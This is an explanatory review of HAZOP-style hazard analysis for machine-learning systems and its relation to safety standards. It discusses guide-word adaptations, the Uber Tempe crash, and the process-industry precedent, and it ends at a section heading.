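# HAZOP-style hazard analysis and safety standards for learning-enabled systems: complement or replacement

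## What a HAZOP does and what a safety standard does

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review in which a team looks for hazardous departures from a design's intent. The team goes through the design one piece at a time, applying short prompts called guide words, such as "no", "more" or "late". Chemical engineers devised the method in the 1960s. Since about 2015, researchers have been adapting it to learning-enabled systems, which are physical or software systems with at least one component produced by machine learning (the ML component). Examples include self-driving cars and underwater robots.

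Companies that build such systems also work to safety standards, which are agreed documents that set out what a developer must do and show before others accept a system as safe. The committees that wrote the established software standards had hand-written programs in mind, and learned components fit those standards badly. Engineers therefore need to know whether a HAZOP-style analysis can work alongside the standards, fill gaps in them, or replace some part of them. The answer depends largely on the purposes of the analysis and the standards, which overlap less than one might expect.

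### The procedure

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) reduces a HAZOP to four steps: form the team, divide the system into elements, consider deviations, and identify hazards with their causes and mitigations. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the international guide IEC 61882, gives a fuller account. A second edition replaced it in 2016, though Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) found the changes consistent with current best practice in the process industries.

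A HAZOP team usually has four to seven people. A leader from outside the design team runs the sessions and a recorder writes them up. A designer explains how a fault could arise, a user explains what effect it would have in operation, and specialists join when needed.

The team then divides the design into nodes. A node is a part or flow of the system whose intent the team can state, such as a pipe, a signal or a step in an operating procedure. Each node has attributes, such as temperature, flow rate, data value or timing. (BSI's terms are "part", "element" and "characteristic".) Complex or dangerous systems need smaller nodes.

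The next step is to combine a guide word with an attribute to describe a deviation from design intent. For example, "no" and "flow" make "no flow". BSI lists eleven classical guide words, with separate interpretations for process plants and programmable electronics.

| Guide word | Meaning | In a process plant | In programmable electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The intent fails completely | No flow | No data or control signal |
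| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data rate too high |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data rate too low |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Impurities | A spurious additional signal |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Incomplete transfer of a fluid | Incomplete data |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Reverse flow | Normally not relevant |
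| Other than | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material | Incorrect data |
| Early, late | Wrong by the clock | Cooling at the wrong time | Signal too early or too late |
| Before, after | Wrong in the sequence | Mixing out of order | Signal out of order |

The guide words and attributes form a grid, which the team works through cell by cell, leaving a cell empty where the pairing makes no sense. When a deviation looks credible, the team reasons back to possible causes and forward to consequences. If the consequences include a system condition that can lead to harm, that condition is a hazard.

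In the last step, the recorder enters causes, consequences, existing safeguards and agreed actions on a worksheet, with a person's name against each action. Some actions become safety requirements, which are design requirements intended to prevent a hazard or limit its effects. BSI permits a shorter record that lists only the problems, but warns that it leaves no proof of a thorough search. A HAZOP that will later be used as evidence therefore needs a complete record, including a justification for each deviation the team dismissed. Pumfrey (1999) reported in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* that complete records had largely replaced the shorter form.

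### A worked example

BSI's introductory example has no software in it. Two pumps feed materials A and B from their tanks into a reactor, where they combine to form a product. A must always be in excess of B, or the reactor may explode. The node is the line from tank A to the reactor, pump included. Its intent is to transfer A continuously, at a higher rate than B. These are some of the worksheet's rows, in shortened form:

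| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material A | Empty tank | Explosion | Consider a low-level alarm, and a trip that stops pump B |
| No transfer of A | Pump stoppage or blocked line | Explosion | Measure the flow of A; add a low-flow alarm and a trip that stops pump B |
| More transfer of A | Wrong pump or impeller | Lower yield, surplus A in the product | Check pump flows during commissioning |
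| Reverse transfer | Reactor pressure above pump pressure | Contamination of tank A | Consider a non-return valve |
| A goes elsewhere as well as to the reactor | Leaks | Pollution, possible explosion | Put the flow sensor as close to the reactor as possible |
| A goes somewhere other than the reactor | Line fracture | Pollution, possible explosion | Specify a trip fast enough to prevent an explosion |

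"More transfer" is only an operability problem, because a surplus of A is safe. Several of the other rows together produce a single safety requirement. "No transfer" leads to the low-flow trip on pump B. "As well as" prompts the team to consider leaks, and therefore where the flow sensor should go. "Other than" adds a condition on how fast the trip must respond. The team needed no probabilities to reach this requirement, but nobody has yet shown that the trip works.

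BSI acknowledges that a HAZOP can miss a hazard that arises from several nodes interacting, because it examines nodes individually. It also covers only what appears on the design drawings, and its success depends heavily on the leader and the team. For a complex system, BSI advises combining HAZOP with other techniques rather than relying on it alone. One is the fault tree, a diagram that links a system-level accident event to combinations of component failures through logic gates. Engineers can use it to study several deviations at once and estimate how likely they are. Another is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from a component's failure and works forward to the effects. A more recent alternative is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a search for unsafe control actions in a model of the system's control loops. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception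 Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes its use in the car industry as increasingly widespread.

### From phenol plants to software

HAZOP came out of a period when chemical plants were growing quickly and often working badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that closed for good within six months of starting up. Both are part of the history of ICI, then a major British chemical company. In 1964 its Heavy Organic Chemicals Division applied "method study", a way of questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. A trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant followed in 1968.

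H. G. Lawley published the first description of HAZOP in 1974. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists three application guides published between 1976 and 1981, then the international standard published in 2001. Qi and colleagues credit Lawley with developing the method, but Crawley gives more credit to Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, who led the 1968 trial.

The use of computers led to variants of HAZOP. From 1988 ICI put every new programmable controller on its sites through a procedure it named CHAZOP, for computer hazard and operability study. Pumfrey points out that this was really a checklist of fairly general questions, on matters such as power supply, drawn from a database of past incidents. Other schemes also came to be called CHAZOP, and *Computer Control and Human Error* surveys several and adds one of its own. A 1993 proposal by Burns and Pitblado was closer to the original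 HAZOP method, with one study of the plant, a second of the signals in its control computer, and a third of the human operators.

Pumfrey's own variant, developed at the University of York in the mid-1990s, is SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). It treats each transfer of information in a software design as a small service and applies six guide words to it:

- omission: the information never arrives;
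- commission: information arrives when none should;
- early and late;
- detectably wrong value;
- undetectably wrong value.

The two value guide words separate deviations that the classical list groups under "other than". The distinction is useful because a wrong value that fails a range check needs a different defence from one that looks normal.

In a trial on a computer-assisted braking system, two researchers spent about 300 hours and recorded 73 deviations across nine main data flows, repeating much of the work as the design changed. At one point they analysed the design as if it already included their proposed changes, so the analysis matched no version of it. Pumfrey concluded that every analysis must refer to one frozen version, a condition that is hard to meet for a component whose developers keep retraining it. He also accepted that the guide words will almost certainly fail to suggest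 some real deviations.

### What a standard adds

A HAZOP produces a list of problems and actions. In Pumfrey's assessment, it does not on its own provide detailed evidence that a system is safe. It informs the design process and gives engineers a structure on which they can later build a safety argument. Molloy and McDermid distinguish between ensuring safety, which means finding the causes of hazards early and deriving requirements that reduce the risk, and assuring it, which means producing evidence that the system meets those requirements. A HAZOP mostly helps to ensure safety, while a safety standard covers both activities.

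A safety standard first sets a life cycle, which runs from concept through design, testing and operation to retirement, and specifies the work the developer must complete in each phase. Hazard analysis is one of many activities in that cycle. A HAZOP fits only at certain points, and BSI says the best time is just before the design freeze, because an early concept does not have enough detail to examine.

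A standard also sets how rigorously developed or reliable a safety function must be, according to the risk the function controls. These grades are called safety integrity levels, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four. At level 3, a protective function that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Engineers can estimate such a figure for hardware that wears out at random, but software faults are systematic, meaning that they are built in from the start. Brazendale (1995), outlining the draft of IEC 61508 for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out separate treatments for random and systematic faults. For systematic faults, a higher level mainly means that developers have to use more demanding design, review and testing techniques. The HAZOP procedure has no equivalent, because although a team may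 rank deviations by risk, the ranking does not determine how much proof each one needs.

The proof can require extensive documentation. An abstract in Adelard's *Research papers* describes an assessment in which the instrument maker Emerson answered more than 300 questions and supplied more than 150 archived documents for each product. Developers often organise such material into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Molloy and McDermid note that standards can require an assurance case, as in the car industry.

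Finally, certification is a decision by someone outside the project, either an authority or an independent assessor, that the developer has supplied the required evidence. A HAZOP has an independent leader, but the designer sits on the team, and under BSI's procedure the team agrees the final report. Outsiders also give weight to compliance with a standard. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for officials who review the safety reports of major-hazard sites, lists references to compliance with IEC 61508 among the evidence they may consider.

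### Why learned components strain the arrangement

In conventional software, a developer writes each line to meet a stated requirement, and a reviewer can trace the line back to it. With an ML component, developers choose the training data, model form and training objective, and an algorithm then uses the data to set the model's numerical parameters. As Molloy and McDermid observe, developers do not explicitly specify or implement what the component does, so there is no line-by-line specification to check it against. An object detector may miss a half-hidden pedestrian while the camera, the processor and the code all work exactly as built. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function as designed or learned is not good enough, even though nothing is broken. One way to measure it is the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the chance that a classifier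 errs on a random input drawn from its real use.

HAZOP also has trouble here, because it looks for deviations from an intent that somebody must state first. Qi and colleagues call the conventional versions, including CHAZOP, obsolete for learning-enabled systems, so they and others have proposed revised guide words.

### Three meanings of "replace"

People who ask whether HAZOP could replace a safety standard may mean any of three things, and each would need different evidence.

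Replacing the whole standard would mean that a developer performs a HAZOP-style analysis instead of following the standard. The analysis would then have to supply the life cycle, grades of rigour, evidence and independent judgement, none of which the procedure above fully contains. BSI rules this out for ordinary systems, describing HAZOP as an enhancement to codes of practice and not a substitute for them.

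In step replacement, which is far more modest, the standard stays in force and the team uses a HAZOP-style method instead of a fault tree, FMEA or STPA for the hazard analysis it calls for. There is precedent for giving HAZOP this kind of role. Pumfrey records that a draft British defence standard of the 1990s named it as a technique that the Ministry of Defence could require on its projects. Whether the swap is wise for a learning-enabled system depends on which method finds more of the hazards that matter.

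Clause replacement lies between the two. Some clauses in software standards assume that a person wrote the code to a specification, and a developer cannot sensibly apply them to a trained network. The proposal is to replace only those clauses with HAZOP-style analysis and keep the rest of the standard. This is difficult because ensuring and assuring are different tasks. Clauses about code mostly require evidence that the software meets its requirements, whereas a HAZOP mostly generates requirements, so a developer who drops such a clause still has to find the missing evidence elsewhere.

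## How guide words have been adapted to machine learning

A team running a HAZOP on a learned component has to decide which parts of the system to treat as nodes and which guide words to apply to them. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. The published adaptations therefore differ considerably. CV-HAZOP, an early one, was a checklist for computer vision. Later researchers have applied guide words to the whole process that produces a model, or only to the model's output, and some have replaced the classical words with the names of known machine-learning faults.

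### HILLS and its three levels

Qi and colleagues developed HILLS, a hierarchical HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems. Their example is an underwater robot that has to find a dock and park there. Software cleans the data from the robot's cameras and other sensors and passes it to YOLO, a widely used object detector. A path planner then uses the positions YOLO outputs. The full project also used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to plan the robot's motion, but the published analysis covers only perception.

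An ordinary HAZOP of this robot can show that a misclassified obstacle might cause a crash. It can do little to explain the misclassification, because the system diagram omits the labelling and training that made the classifier unreliable. HILLS therefore adds two levels below the system, with eleven nodes in all.

| Level | Nodes in the underwater example |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
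| ML lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | Feature extraction; object detection |

(Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Localisation sits a little oddly in its row, since the robot does it while running.)

At the system level, the team applies guide words much as analysts would in a chemical plant. For the data flow from camera to classifier, the guide word "no" and the parameter "action" give the deviation "no action". The robot then drifts with the current, and the hazard is an "erratic trajectory" into an unsafe area. One possible cause is a brief loss of sensor data. The suggested mitigations include a second, acoustic guidance system and a rule that the robot keeps the maximum safe distance when it is uncertain.

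The ML-lifecycle level covers building the model. A mistake there involves no moving hardware and cannot injure anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call its result a latent hazard. They redefine three classical guide words for these lower levels and add five new ones.

| Guide word | Origin | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Redefined | Incomplete structure, definition or setting |
| Less | Redefined | A smaller amount of data |
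| More | Redefined | A large amount of data |
| Wrong | New | Wrong setting or data value |
| Invalid | New | Invalid data value or flow, possibly in conflict with another component |
| Incomplete | New | Incomplete data value |
| Perturbed | New | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | New | Nobody can label part of the data |

The new word "wrong" is close to the classical "other than", and "incomplete" is close to "part of". "Perturbed" departs further from the classical list, which deals with accidents, because it assumes an adversary. Qi and colleagues record the problems they find with it as security threats, separate from latent hazards. One threat is data poisoning, in which someone contaminates the training data, and the suggested defence is a detector that checks where the data came from. The worksheets also use "imprecise", which is in neither list and suggests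 that the team was still improvising.

At the inner-ML level, the nodes are parts of the network. Each layer is a node in a model of up to five layers, while in a larger model such as YOLO, the team groups layers into functional blocks. Applying the guide word "wrong" to feature extraction identifies latent hazards such as lost image information, which a badly set pooling layer (a layer that condenses the image data) can cause. Much of this reads like debugging advice. For example, one row lists a deeper network as the recommended fix for imprecise feature extraction. It is also hard to state the intent of one block of a trained network as precisely as "transfer A at a higher rate than B". Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip this level if it has already mitigated every hazard at higher levels, because they assume that higher-level fixes are easier.

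### From a labelling error to an erratic trajectory

The benefit of the extra levels is easiest to see in a single chain of events, which might start when an annotator mislabels obstacles in some training images.

1. At the labelling node, "wrong" and "label" make the deviation "wrong label", with human error as its cause.
2. The latent hazard is low prediction accuracy.
3. At the system level, low accuracy shows up as misclassification, which Qi and colleagues list among the possible causes of a crash or a failure to turn at an obstacle.
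4. The robot enters an unsafe area, which is their definition of an erratic trajectory.

Developers can intervene differently at each stage. They can check the labels, require the classifier's reliability on critical objects to exceed a threshold (which the worksheet leaves as "X"), or make the robot keep its distance when it is uncertain. A system-level HAZOP would probably have found only the last of these measures.

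However, no single row in the published worksheets covers the whole causal chain. The system-level rows for an erratic trajectory list missing or corrupted sensor data as causes, while misclassification appears only in the accompanying text. The team therefore has to link the rows, and Qi and colleagues propose using the guide words to do it. If the same word appears at two levels, the team should consider whether one deviation causes the other. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level might explain "no action" at the system level. They extend the rule to pairs of words where one includes the other, such as "no" and "part of", and to words with similar meanings.

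The rule works in some places, such as the link from "wrong setting" at the hyperparameter node to "wrong extracting" inside the network, where a wrong hyperparameter is one of the listed causes. But it fails on the labelling chain. The system-level row that shares the word "wrong" is "wrong value", and its hazard is a loss of communication after a hardware breakdown or conflicting information. The erratic trajectory is listed under "no action" and "part of action", so a team that followed the shared word would reach the wrong hazard.

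Qi and colleagues admit that choosing guide words is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause, so the rule works only in the ideal case where the words are identical. They sketch a Bayesian network that would connect the levels with probabilities, but leave other alternatives to future work.

The HILLS paper presents its method as the first HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems that explicitly considers the internal behaviour of ML. It concludes that HILLS complements HAZOP, which is a milder claim than its opening remark that the conventional versions are obsolete. HILLS aims to cover all potential hazards, but the evidence is one case study, with no comparison against another method. The paper also does not map HILLS to any certification standard, so a developer would still have to work out which clause, if any, each worksheet helps to satisfy.

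### Guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid take a narrower scope, examining what a vehicle's perception software reports about the world rather than the training process. They focus on this "world model" because the decision-making software has no other source to check it against and must treat it as true. Even a faultless planner will drive into a pedestrian missing from the world model. Molloy and McDermid call a significant mismatch between the model and reality a hazardous internal system state.

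Molloy and McDermid started from the classical HAZOP list rather than from SHARD, the York method for software, because SHARD implicitly assumes simple flows such as single numbers, and a camera image is much richer. They produced ten guide words.

| Guide word | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element of the scene |
| More | Reports more elements than are relevant |
| Less | Reports fewer elements than are relevant |
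| As well as | Reports an element that is not there |
| Part of | Fails to report an element that is there |
| Other than | Gives an element the wrong class, such as static object for pedestrian |
| Reverse | Flips the sign of a value, such as approaching for receding |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires, perhaps triggering a needless response |
| Late | Identifies an object later than safety requires |
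| Intermittent | Reports an element in some images and not in others, or keeps changing its class |

The researchers dropped "before" and "after" because they care about what is in the world model, not the order in which it got there. "No" and "part of" mean nearly the same thing. The researchers concede that experience might reduce much of the list to false positives and false negatives. "More" and "less" may still be useful when the software miscounts several objects of one kind.

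The added guide word is "intermittent". Although it could be treated as a special case of "no", Molloy and McDermid wanted teams to consider it explicitly because real perception systems have malfunctioned in this way. They note that total camera failure is now rare, but that manufacturers control intermittent faults less well.

Their examples come from real systems. One program for guiding aircraft on the ground detected joins in the concrete in addition to the painted lines ("more"). A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"). The cloud error was probably harmless, because the phantom truck would vanish as the car moved on. The moon error could make a car slow down for no visible reason and cause a rear-end collision. The guide words only suggest possible deviations, and the team needs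 to know the design and the road situation to tell which ones are dangerous.

The analysis takes place after a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, once the designers have settled on the sensors and the type of model. The team first writes a scenario that covers such things as the type of road, the goal, the triggering condition and the outcomes that count as success or failure. It then fills in a table with nine columns. Here is one row from their analysis of a camera-based lane-centring system, turned on its side:

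| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic lane centring |
| Parameter (their term for an attribute) | Recognition of the drivable area |
| Guide word | As well as |
| Deviation | The software treats some area beside the road as drivable |
| Hazard | The car may steer onto that area |
| Situation | Motorway |
| Consequences | Driving on the hard shoulder or verge, with a possible collision |
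| Causes | Misinterpreted camera data; value out of range; conflict with internal data |
| Derived safety requirements | Not filled in |

The situation column is useful, since in a town the same deviation could put the car in a cycle lane or on the pavement.

The missing requirements are more awkward. Molloy and McDermid leave them out of all their published tables and discuss a few in the text. One is that software should detect and reject impossible values, such as a forward-facing radar reporting the "reverse" of the distance to the car in front, which would place that car behind or inside the one carrying the radar. They mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values. The requirement is a good one, but it has nothing to do with learning. Where the learned part is at fault, the causes column usually contains only "incorrect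 interpretation of camera data", and a developer cannot work out from that what to change. Working that out would require a lifecycle analysis like the one in HILLS.

The tables also contain a mistake that shows how much depends on the people doing the analysis. The emergency-braking appendix lists braking too early as the result of overestimating a distance, but an overestimate should make the car brake too late. The guide word led to the right question in both tables, but only the cruise-control table gives the correct result, that the car gets too close.

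Molloy and McDermid intend their method to provide input to AMLAS, a York process for assuring ML components. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the component, and they know of no analysis method that helps to identify those requirements. They offer theirs as a first step towards filling that gap. They acknowledge that the analysis treats each type of sensor separately, although real cars combine several, and that it leaves out failures that affect many functions at once. They answer the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway by saying that such faults keep turning up in cars on the road. They are right, but this shows only that designers miss such faults, not that guide words would have caught them.

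### The Tempe crash

The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate the guide words "late" and "intermittent", and write that the system identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. But the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

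| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
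| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions, which erased the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It treated an object of class "other" as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. The software planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later steering around her was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

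The system detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, but determined too late that she was in its path. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and Uber had limited both automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from these figures gives a stopping distance of about 40 metres. The car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision.

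A team using Molloy and McDermid's guide words might have written rows like these:

| Guide word | Deviation | Why it is dangerous in this design | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | The software classes a pedestrian as a vehicle or bicycle | It expects her to move along the lane | Use observed motion to predict the path, whatever the class |
| Intermittent | Her class keeps changing | Each change erases her earlier positions | Keep the positions when the class changes |
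| Late | The software recognises the conflict 1.2 seconds before impact | Braking within the limits can no longer prevent the collision | Brake as hard as permitted anyway, to reduce the harm |

Uber adopted the second and third of these requirements after the crash.

This illustration is persuasive but weak evidence for the method. The "intermittent" row depends on a participant knowing that the tracker discards old positions. Without that knowledge, a flickering label looks like a nuisance. Molloy and McDermid also chose their guide words partly by studying reported failures of perception systems, so a famous failure of that kind cannot serve as an independent test.

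Failures outside perception also contributed to the Uber crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk-assessment procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was in control. Applying guide words to a world model would not lead a team to any of these problems. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and if a team's statement of intent omits them too, the team may never apply the guide words to them.

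### Accurate outputs that are still dangerous

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, approach this problem of intent more directly. They sort the hazardous outputs of an ML component by two questions rather than by guide words. The first is whether the component is performing in operation as it did during validation ("expected") or in a way its developers had not anticipated. The second is whether the output is accurate, meaning close to the true or optimal answer, or contains an error large enough to matter. They give examples of all four combinations.

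| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly locates old markings that no longer apply, and follows them out of its lane | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected | A drone trained by reinforcement learning banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, although the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

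This scheme adds the "accurate" column. Smith and colleagues separate three limits that engineers tend to conflate: how close an output must be to count as accurate, how close it must be to meet the requirement, and how far off it can be before the system becomes unsafe. An output can count as accurate and still make the system unsafe. In that case the component has done what it was trained to do, and the fault lies in what the developers chose to reward or in the data they supplied.

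Whether guide words can find such hazards depends on how the team writes down the intent. If the intent is "locate lane markings", detecting the old markings is not a deviation. If it is "locate the markings that currently apply", detecting the old ones is a deviation under "other than". The four modes are less helpful for thinking of specific errors, because "unexpected with error" covers missed, late and flickering detections alike. The two approaches look more useful together, with guide words used to generate cases and the modes used to check whether the team has overlooked cases where the detection is accurate.

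Smith and colleagues also say more about evidence than most guide-word papers do. For the accurate modes, they ask for training and test data that include the known conditions leading to each hazard. For the modes with error, they ask for valid safety thresholds that the training process takes into account. For unexpected outputs, they rely more on monitoring and backup systems in operation, since developers cannot easily prevent what they did not foresee. They concede that the expected and unexpected modes have some of the same causes and differ little in their effect on safety. They intend the scheme to be used alongside FMEA, not as a substitute, and do not claim that it is complete.

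### Guide words from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals take two approaches, and the first uses guide words that directly name machine-learning faults. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts HAZOP for British industry, using the example of a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Chambers works in HSE's science division, but the proposal is not HSE policy.

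| Attribute | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space |
| Training data quality | Bias amplification | It detects some types of object, such as dark ones, less well |
| Model confidence | Overconfidence | It overestimates its clearance and attempts risky manoeuvres |
| Algorithm state | Drift | Its performance degrades over time |
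| Feature importance | Generalisation failure | It responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles |

"Drift" describes a system that was acceptable when the team examined it but no longer is a year later. Neither HILLS nor the perception list has a word for this. Chambers's intended audience, plant engineers working with AI specialists, should also find these words easy to learn.

A drawback of guide words like "bias amplification" is that they already name the problem, so a list of them works more like a checklist of known faults, as Pumfrey said of the original CHAZOP. A classical guide word means almost nothing until someone joins it to an attribute, so it can lead a team to a problem nobody has named.

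Chambers uses the "drift" finding in a layer of protection analysis, in which engineers multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. In an illustrative worksheet, Chambers assumes one drift-related navigation error every ten years. Four safeguards, with failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, reduce the collision rate to one in a million per year, against a target of one in 100,000. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the first one, a learned anomaly detector, may fail together with the main system if both learned from similar data. If that detector gave no protection, the rate would rise tenfold and only just meet the target. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot take independence between protection layers for granted with AI, and that continuing oversight should replace one-off assessments.

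The other approach keeps the general guide words but changes what they apply to. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analyse MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development to hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. They take SHARD's guide words, with a single "value" guide word, and reinterpret each for a "robotic service", which may involve sensing, deciding or moving. For example, "early" covers a robot that responds before the conditions for a task are met, and "value" covers both a misread sensor and excessive force.

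These guide words are not specific to learning, but the results suggest that this did little harm. Many of the hazards that Stefanakos and colleagues found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than failed components. They used SHARD's guide words for technical and procedural deviations, and added STPA for unsafe control actions arising from interaction with users. They also warn, much as Pumfrey did, that the findings lose much of their value if the finished robot departs from the design they analysed.

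### Reinforcement learning and language models

Most of this work concerns perception, where the intended output is fairly easy to state. It is much harder to state what a reinforcement-learning policy should do at each moment, and for these policies researchers have turned to STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) starts with a trained agent and keeps STPA's first step, in which analysts define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then search for loss scenarios by experiment instead of by studying the control structure, retrain the agent, and repeat. Testing replaces much of the group discussion, which makes sense when nobody can read the policy's logic from a diagram.

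The problem of intent is even harder with language models, because users state their intent in loose everyday language. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI analysed Codex, an early model for writing computer code. They argue that the hazards and failure modes of ML models are often too poorly understood to begin a hazard analysis in the conventional way, so they first measured what the model could do and then built the analysis on the results. They found, for example, that Codex coped with relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more. Codex is now far behind current models, but the difficulty that Khlaaf and colleagues identified remains: a single word in a prompt could decide whether the output was right, and a prompt is a poor substitute for a design intent.

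*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also uses STPA, applying it to a language-model tool that carries out hazard analyses. One of the tool's rules is to ask the engineer after each major section what to add, remove or correct.

The closest thing to a guide-word method for such systems is EHAZOP, which addresses ethics. *Stories and Computing* describes how it applies guide words to a robot's functions to find "ethical hazards", features that could lead to ethical harm. Its designers recommend it for public-facing robots but say it can also apply to an AI with no body. Menon and Rainer (2025) propose a wider family of such techniques, X-HAZOP, which they present as a reproducible process that still leaves room for creativity.

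A search for HAZOP and language models mostly turns up papers that use the model to perform a HAZOP on another system. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tested whether carefully written prompts could enable a language model to support early hazard identification for a portable water production system. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) examines the same idea for process plants and calls for better prompting, specialised training and stronger reasoning to improve reliability. Both papers apply HAZOP to conventional plants, so their results are not direct evidence of whether guide words can find the hazards of a learned component.

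## The case for using HAZOP inside existing standards

The established safety standards each require the developer to identify hazards early in the project, and most leave the choice of method open. Where the choice is open, a developer can meet the requirement with the results of a HAZOP, such as a completed HILLS worksheet or a table of perception deviations. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether HAZOP complements or replaces such a standard.

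### The precedent in the process industry

Chemical companies have worked this way for decades. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, issued its rule on dangerous processes in February 1992 (*Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, 1992). The regulation, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to analyse hazards with at least one of these methods: what-if analysis, checklists, a combination of the two, HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees or "an appropriate equivalent methodology". A second federal rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, has a similar list and accepts analyses that a company has already done for OSHA.

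The rule mostly covers what must accompany a HAZOP, not how to run one, so a company that carried out an excellent HAZOP and did nothing else would be breaking the law. The team must include an employee who knows the process and someone who knows the method. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations, document how, and keep the records for the life of the process. A team must also update the analysis at least every five years. Separate paragraphs cover operating procedures, training, the inspection of emergency shutdown systems, and a safety review before start-up.

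If a plant needs an automatic protective system, the HAZOP findings go through two further stages. In BSI's reactor example, the HAZOP team proposed a low-flow alarm and a trip on pump B to prevent an explosion if pump A stops, but did not determine how reliable the trip must be. Determining this requires a second analysis, often the layer of protection analysis that Chambers applied to the factory vehicle.

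Suppose that pump A stops once every five years, that operators fail to act on the alarm one time in ten, and that the company will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Without the trip, explosions would occur 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year. The highest acceptable chance that the trip fails when needed is therefore

0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005,

or one demand in 200. This falls within safety integrity level 2, which runs from one failure in 100 demands to one in 1,000.

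In the last stage, engineers apply IEC 61511, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to process plants. It governs how they specify, design, test and maintain the trip so that it achieves level 2.

The second analysis can also expose a problem that the HAZOP left open. If the alarm and the trip use the same flow meter, a broken meter disables both, so the engineers can no longer count the alarm as a separate safeguard. The trip must then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which is level 3. The HAZOP worksheet specifies only a flow measurement, an alarm and a trip, and a team could reasonably have added nothing more.

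This arrangement uses HAZOP and IEC 61511 together. The HAZOP identifies the scenario, the second analysis sets the target, and the standard governs the equipment that has to meet it.

### Where the standards leave room

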